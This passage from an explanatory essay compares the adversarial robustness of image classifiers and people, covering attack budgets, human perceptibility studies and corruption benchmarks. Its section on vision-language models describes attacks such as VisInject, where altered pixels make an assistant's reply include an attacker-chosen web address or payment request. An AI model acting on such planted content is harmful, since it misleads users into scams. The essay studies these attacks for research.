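Adversarial training can also make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack", the attacker submits unmodified pictures until the model gets one wrong. The standard CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench misclassifies about one clean picture in 19, while the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues misclassifies about one in 8, which makes it easier to beat this way.

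Goodfellow dissents from this part of the paper he co-wrote. He argues that for security, it usually matters less how many errors a model makes than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The fast gradient sign method leads straight to an error from almost any picture. He would choose between two models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. Suppose that a share p of inputs comes from an attacker who keeps to the budget. With the clean and robust accuracies of the same two networks, the adversarially trained one is better overall when

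87.14(1 − p) + 44.04p > 94.78(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 15%. For another pair of models, the paper gives 7.1%. Either figure could be realistic for a spam filter, but seems high for an app that sorts people's own holiday photographs.

Small budgets are easiest to justify when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case might find it. The budget only limits this search to changes that shouldn't affect the answer, and nobody has to be deceived by them.

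### Unrestricted attacks and human judges

Researchers who drop the norm budget call the results unrestricted adversarial examples, but they use the term in two ways. In the bird-or-bicycle contest of Brown and colleagues, there is no original picture, and attackers may submit an obviously doctored bird. A model can't win by always abstaining, because it must answer correctly on at least 80% of a set of clean pictures. The main prize is for the first model that goes 90 days without a confident mistake.

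Fazlija and colleagues instead define adversarial examples relative to an original picture, and they restore the perceptual condition by asking people to rate how modified a picture looks. Participants judge each picture on its own and may never see the original, so the rating measures how suspicious a picture looks more than how visibly it differs from the original.

Their framework, SCOOTER, sets out how to collect such ratings online in about 18 minutes per person. After the colour-vision test, participants see six pairs of pictures and must pick out the modified one in at least five. They then rate 50 real photographs and 50 pictures altered by one attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six more pictures serve as attention checks, and anyone who fails two is excluded.

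A study may find no significant difference between two sets of ratings simply because it had too few participants. SCOOTER therefore calls an attack imperceptible only if a statistical test shows that the average ratings of real and altered pictures differ by less than 0.2 points.

In a study with 346 participants, Fazlija and colleagues tested six published attacks on an adversarially trained ImageNet network. Three of the attacks recolour pictures, and the other three use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators.

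| Attack | Type | Participants | Fooled the network | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 50 | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 50 | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 50 | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | Colour | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
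| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

All six failed, and even the smallest gap was more than five times the permitted 0.2. The attack that fooled the network most often was also the easiest for people to spot, and the one that fooled it least often was the hardest.

The same real photographs got lower ratings in the AdvPP and ACA experiments than in the others. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that subtler alterations made participants unsure about everything they saw. The average rating for real photographs varied by 0.44 points between experiments, so a 0.2-point margin is meaningful only when people rated the images in the same session.

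The participants had practised spotting alterations and were looking for them, which people scrolling through a website usually aren't. The alterations also looked more obvious than in the original papers. Fazlija and colleagues suggest this is partly because the attacks targeted an adversarially trained network, which may force an attack to make larger changes. The results contradict the claim that these attacks are imperceptible in general, but the alterations might be harder to spot when the same methods are used against an ordinary network.

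A full study costs about £215, so Fazlija and colleagues also tried cheaper ways to judge the pictures. The AI model GPT-4o could rate a full set of altered pictures for less than $5. It flagged 89% to 95% of the pictures from four of the attacks, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. A combined score from eight automatic measures of image quality did worse. It ranked Natural Color Fool as the best attack, although people had found it the most obvious.

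### Attacks on vision-language models

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and reply in text. Papers on recent attacks against them still mostly define the attacker's limits by what people can see. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) seeks one altered picture that produces the attacker's chosen reply to many different questions. It calls the perturbation imperceptible, but its formula expresses this only as an Lp budget.

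*VEAttack* (2025) judges visibility by looking at examples. In one, two rival attacks left the outline of a fruit on a green leaf, while *VEAttack*'s version looked nearly the same as the original. The rivals worked without access to the target model, and the paper explains that such attacks often need heavier noise to transfer between models. An attack's visibility can therefore depend on how much the attacker knows about the target model.

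*VisInject* (2026) describes its human participant more fully. A user uploads a picture to an assistant and asks an innocent question, unaware that an attacker has altered the pixels to make the reply include a chosen phrase, such as a web address or a request for payment details. The noise budget is 16/255, which people usually notice when they compare the two versions side by side. But a user who got the picture from somewhere else has no original to compare it with, so the picture only has to look unsuspicious. Subtlety probably matters more here than it does for the licence plate or the cheque, though the change still doesn't have to be indistinguishable.

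The targeted attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) has the stricter condition that the altered picture remain "visually identical to the source" while the model describes a different picture. Even if the change is invisible, someone who looks at a photograph of a dog and reads that it shows a lorry will know that something is wrong, although they may blame the model and never suspect an attacker. People are more likely to believe the false description when nobody compares it with the picture, for instance when software captions thousands of images or a blind person relies on the text. In those situations, nobody would notice a visible change either.

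## What it means to say machines are less robust than people

Someone who says that machines are less robust than people may mean any of four things, and only one of them is circular:

| Claim | Circular? |
|---|---|
| Machines fail on pictures chosen because people get them right | Yes |
| Machines change their answers within a fixed budget and people don't | No, if nobody chose the budget or the pictures by people's answers |
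| Machines lose more accuracy under distortions chosen without looking at either side's mistakes | No |
| Attackers have methods that work on machines and none that work as well on people | No, but it describes attackers' tools more than anyone's eyesight |

### Choosing pictures by who fails

Suppose an experimenter shows 1,000 perturbed pictures to a model and to a group of people. Each side labels 700 correctly, and a picture that fools one side is no more likely than any other to fool the other side. The expected counts are:

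| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 490 | 210 |
| **People wrong** | 210 | 90 |

People and the model are equally accurate overall. But if the experimenter keeps only the pictures that the model mislabels and people label correctly, 210 remain, and people score 100% on them and the model 0% by construction. On the 210 pictures that the model labels correctly and people mislabel, the scores are reversed.

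Selection can even hide the fact that a model is more accurate than people. If the model labelled 900 of the pictures correctly and people only 600, about 60 pictures would still fool the model but not people, and people would look perfect if they were judged on those 60 alone.

Research on adversarial examples often selects pictures that the model gets wrong and people get right. An attack searches until it finds a picture that the model gets wrong, and the picture then counts only if people still label it correctly. SCOOTER's definition includes this requirement, so the most common human answer is right for every picture that qualifies.

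Choosing only the pictures that a model gets wrong also distorts the comparison. Bartoldson and colleagues asked both people and GPT-4 to label the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled their best network, and GPT-4 got 44.12% of them right. People's score on the whole test set included full marks for the pictures that the network got right. Scored in the same way, GPT-4 would reach 85.31%, compared with 73.71% for the network and 90.46% for people.

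GPT-4 also looks far more robust than the network by this method, but nobody had attacked GPT-4. The attack searched for inputs that the network gets wrong, so any person or model that makes different mistakes will do better on them. This must also explain some of people's lead over the network.

### A data set to defeat each side

Wichmann and Geirhos imagine two data sets, one selected to favor people and the other to favor networks. The first contains only adversarial pictures and pictures taken from slightly different viewpoints. Networks could score 0% on it, while people would hardly notice the difficulty. The second contains pictures with ordinary distortions, chosen because people consistently fail on them and networks do well.

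Nobody could build both sets if people and networks recognised pictures in the same way, so the thought experiment supports the conclusion that they don't. It doesn't tell us which side is more robust. For that, we need to know how many pictures there are of each kind. In a fixed collection of N pictures,

people's accuracy − model's accuracy = (pictures only people get right − pictures only the model gets right) / N

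In the example, both counts are 210, so the difference is zero. Readers need the experimenter to publish both sets.

Researchers can measure how much two observers' mistakes overlap with error consistency. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, and they are both right or both wrong on a share c of the pictures, it is

κ = (c − c_chance) / (1 − c_chance), where c_chance = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

In the example, c is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, the value expected by chance, so κ is 0. If the same 300 pictures had fooled both sides, κ would be 1 and both selected sets would be empty.

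The two sets in the thought experiment aren't equally easy to fill, however. An attacker can turn almost any clear photograph into one that fools an ordinary network, but people fail only on pictures distorted enough to be hard to make out. This asymmetry is some evidence of a real gap in robustness, but it is weaker than it looks because nobody can search for people's failures the way an attacker searches for a network's.

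### Noise and blur

Distorting pictures by a method chosen in advance avoids this kind of selection. Wichmann and Geirhos describe an early experiment that tested people and three networks of the time, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, on 13 distortions. People chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. When the pictures had enough random noise to reduce all three networks to guessing, people still got 50% to 60% right. Training a network on one distortion made it better than people at that distortion but hardly helped with others.

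That result is now out of date. Geirhos, Narayanappa and Mitzkus (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of unusual pictures. The best models did better than people on most of the sets. Wichmann and Geirhos add that networks trained on at least 14 million pictures came close to human accuracy overall, and two surpassed it. But none came near human accuracy on pictures blurred by low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail. Even the best networks' errors matched people's errors only about half as well as people's errors matched each other's.

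People in this experiment saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds before a mask appeared. The comparison was therefore with what Geirhos and colleagues call "human feedforward performance", and people might have done better with more time.

The choice of distortions also affects the comparison. Borji notes that people struggle to recognise objects in photographic negatives or pictures with scrambled colour channels, though he doubts that these are serious shortcomings. A test using only negatives could favour a network that had trained on them. Blur and noise are worth testing because they are common in real photographs, but an average over distortions still depends on which ones the experimenter included.

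### Comparing whole curves

Comparing people and machines at a single noise strength can also mislead, because the experimenter's choice of strength can determine which does better. Suppose people's accuracy stays at 95% under mild noise and drops to 20% under heavy noise, while a network's falls gradually from 98% on clean pictures to 40% under heavy noise. The network is more accurate on clean pictures and under heavy noise, but people are more accurate at some strengths in between.

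Borji therefore proposes plotting accuracy against perturbation size and comparing the whole curves for people and models. He objects that the usual definition of robustness counts only a model's performance on small perturbations. A fully robust observer would be right at every size, which neither models nor people are. Borji takes the correct answers from experts or physical measurements rather than the average person, so the human curve can fall below 100% and ordinary viewers aren't judged against their own labels.

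Curves of this kind exist for random distortions. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested 21 models and 7,718 people on 14 distortions. They measured the strength of each distortion with Visual Information Fidelity, which estimates how much of a picture's visible information survives. Their scale runs from 0 for an intact picture to 1 for one that has lost all of this information. Nine of the distortions also appear in ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark with five preset strengths for each distortion. For those nine, they found that the benchmark's pictures covered only 33% to 59% of the scale.

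No model matched people's accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. The three best models did better than people on Gaussian noise once its strength passed 0.85. Shen and colleagues conclude that the gap is larger than earlier work had found.

Their test for matching people is strict, though. It uses the score

1 − (area by which people's curve lies above the model's) / (area under people's curve)

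which reaches 1 only if the model never falls below people at any strength. Suppose the area under people's curve is 0.80, and the model trails people by a total area of 0.02 at some strengths but leads by 0.05 at others. The model's average accuracy is higher, 0.83 compared with 0.80, but its score is 0.975 and it counts as not matching people. Shen and colleagues report the model's lead separately for this reason.

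Some of the gap also reflects a network's training data. After further training on about 12,000 distorted pictures, a standard ResNet-50's score for glass blur, which makes a picture look as if seen through frosted glass, rose from 0.569 to 0.770.

### A scale built from human accuracy

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, define the strength of a distortion by how much it lowers people's accuracy. They reanalysed the 2021 human answers for 14 kinds of picture and compared them with 31 models. They convert each accuracy a into a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), and then compute

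score = (mean logit, distorted − mean logit, undistorted) / standard deviation of the undistorted logits

For undistorted pictures, the mean logit was 2.14, or an accuracy of about 89%, and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that reduces everyone's accuracy to 50% has a logit of 0, about 7.6 standard deviations below that mean, so its score is about −7.6 whether it is noise or blur. The pictures fell into four groups by score, from those that people find about as easy as undistorted ones to those on which they can only guess.

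The models usually beat people on the easiest group of pictures. People often beat the models on the hard but still recognisable pictures under low-pass filtering. Xu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models and people make the same mistakes. No model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. Models trained on pictures paired with text agreed with people most consistently. Convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, agreed with people more than vision transformers did under moderate distortion, but less under severe distortion.

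A scale built from human accuracy makes people look consistent, because it gives two distortions the same score when people find them about equally hard. A model may still find one harder than the other. If Xu and colleagues had built the scale from one network's accuracy, people would have looked inconsistent. The scale is still useful for comparing models at a known level of human difficulty and for excluding pictures that people can't recognise at all.

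The 31 models don't include any large conversational AI system. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested four families of newer vision-language models under 133 combinations of distortion and strength. Mild glass blur lowered accuracy on one benchmark by about 8 percentage points on average, and some resampling and warping lowered it by up to 34. How severe a distortion looked poorly predicted how much accuracy the models lost. These figures show that current models are still fragile, but measuring the gap between models and people would require asking people the same questions about the same pictures.

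### Objects in unusual poses

Wichmann and Geirhos describe an experiment in which unusual viewpoints lowered most networks' accuracy from 70–80% to below 20%. The experimenters had searched for viewpoints that were hard for networks, so the drop is close to a worst case. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) started from random rotations instead, so their results can be used to estimate how much choosing hard viewpoints inflates the gap.

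They rendered 51 objects in 180 random poses each and had a network called EfficientNet label the images. For each object, they kept an upright view, a rotated view that EfficientNet labeled correctly and, if there was one, a rotated view that it mislabeled. Then 24 people and 12 other models chose between the correct label and a wrong one taken from EfficientNet's guesses.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
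|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

EfficientNet had misclassified 45 of the 96 rotated pictures, or 47%. It fails on about 14.5% of random poses, so the test contained about three times as many of its failures as a random sample would. The other five vision networks also did worse on those 45 pictures, scoring 54.2% on them and 80.0% on the rest, while people did about equally well on both.

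If we give the two groups their natural weights, the networks' average becomes

0.145 × 54.2% + 0.855 × 80.0% ≈ 76%

and their gap to unhurried people shrinks from about 32 percentage points to 23. This is a rough correction, since the 14.5% comes from an earlier study and the wrong labels still came from EfficientNet. But selection can't explain the whole gap. On the pictures that EfficientNet got right, a choice that favours networks, the best of the five scored 82% and people nearly 100%.

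Viewing time made as much difference as whether the observer was a person or a network. People who saw each picture for 40 milliseconds scored about the same as the networks but made different mistakes. The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while people confused a jellyfish with a lampshade. A standard vision network can't use extra time, because it processes every picture in the same fixed number of steps.

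Gemini 1.5 Flash almost matched unhurried people in 2024, so "machines" is too broad a term for the models that did worse than people in this comparison. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have done well because it can use the two labels to reinterpret the picture, as people can, or because its training data was different.

### What a fair attack would require

Random distortions measure average performance, whereas an adversarial attack looks for the worst case. To compare people and machines in the worst case without circularity, an experimenter would have to meet three conditions:

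1. Both sides face the same budget, fixed before anyone sees the results.
2. Each observer's answer to the altered picture is compared with that observer's own answer to the clean one.
3. One attack searches for the person's mistakes and another for the machine's.

The starting pictures must also come from a source that doesn't depend on either side's errors.

When each observer's answers to attacked pictures are compared with their own answers to clean ones, neither people nor machines set the correct answers for the other. But people sometimes answer differently when they see the same picture again. If someone changes 3% of their answers on seeing the clean pictures again and 8% on seeing attacked ones, the attack accounts for about 5 percentage points. An ordinary network needs no such correction because it always gives the same answer to the same picture.

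Shen and colleagues' results show how this can go wrong. They also measured how often the answer to a distorted picture matched the answer to the clean one, and with a little Gaussian noise every network scored higher than people. But no participant saw the same picture twice, so the human score must compare different people's answers. Disagreement about the clean picture can therefore lower the human score, but not a network's, because a network always gives the same picture the same answer.

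The budget must also be small enough to preserve what the picture shows, which 8/255 doesn't always do for CIFAR-10.

An attack aimed at a person is by far the hardest condition to meet. For a network, software can compute the gradient, which is how the output changes with each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 picture, in a single backward calculation. An attacker without gradients can try many altered pictures and keep the ones that move the answer towards the intended one, but this is very slow with people because their answers are noisy. Suppose the search needs 5,000 trial pictures, with 100 answers to each to estimate the response rate to within about 10 percentage points. People in Ollikka and colleagues' experiment took about 2 seconds per unhurried answer, so attacking one photograph would take about 280 hours. By then the person would have seen versions of the same photograph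 half a million times, which would probably affect their answers.

Experimenters could spread the work over many people, but they would then find weaknesses that the group shares and miss those of individuals. They could also weaken the attack on the machine by making the perturbations with other networks and showing the results to both the machine and people. Veerabadran and colleagues did this with two-level perturbations, which influenced people far less than they influenced a network that hadn't been used to make them. This is better than comparing a machine that the attack targets with people it doesn't, but it still favours people, because networks have more in common with each other than with a person. Controversial stimuli have a similar limit, since researchers design them to make models disagree rather than to find people's mistakes.

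The claim that attackers can fool machines but not people partly reflects the access attackers have to machines. Borji argues that illusions take skill to create, while one step along the gradient is enough to fool many networks. Whatever its cause, that difference matters a great deal to anyone defending a network. But people could have as many weak spots as networks and still look as safe as they do now, because nobody would know where to search for them.

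### How much of the gap survives

For ordinary networks, the gap is too large for these biases to explain. At a budget of 8/255, an attack reduces such a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero. To do the same to people, an attack would have to make them misclassify every picture, and nothing in the experiments on people suggests that this is possible. If the crocodile conjecture is right, a perturbation about a third the size of 8/255 would not make people misclassify even a single clear photograph.

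The gap is much smaller for the best-defended networks. People lead Bartoldson and colleagues' network by about 17 points, and an attack aimed at people would have to make them fail nearly three times as often as they do now to erase that lead. The lead probably overstates people's advantage, since Gaziv and colleagues needed perturbations only about twice as large to mislead people as they did to mislead a comparable robust network. But a stronger attack on the network could lower its score a little.
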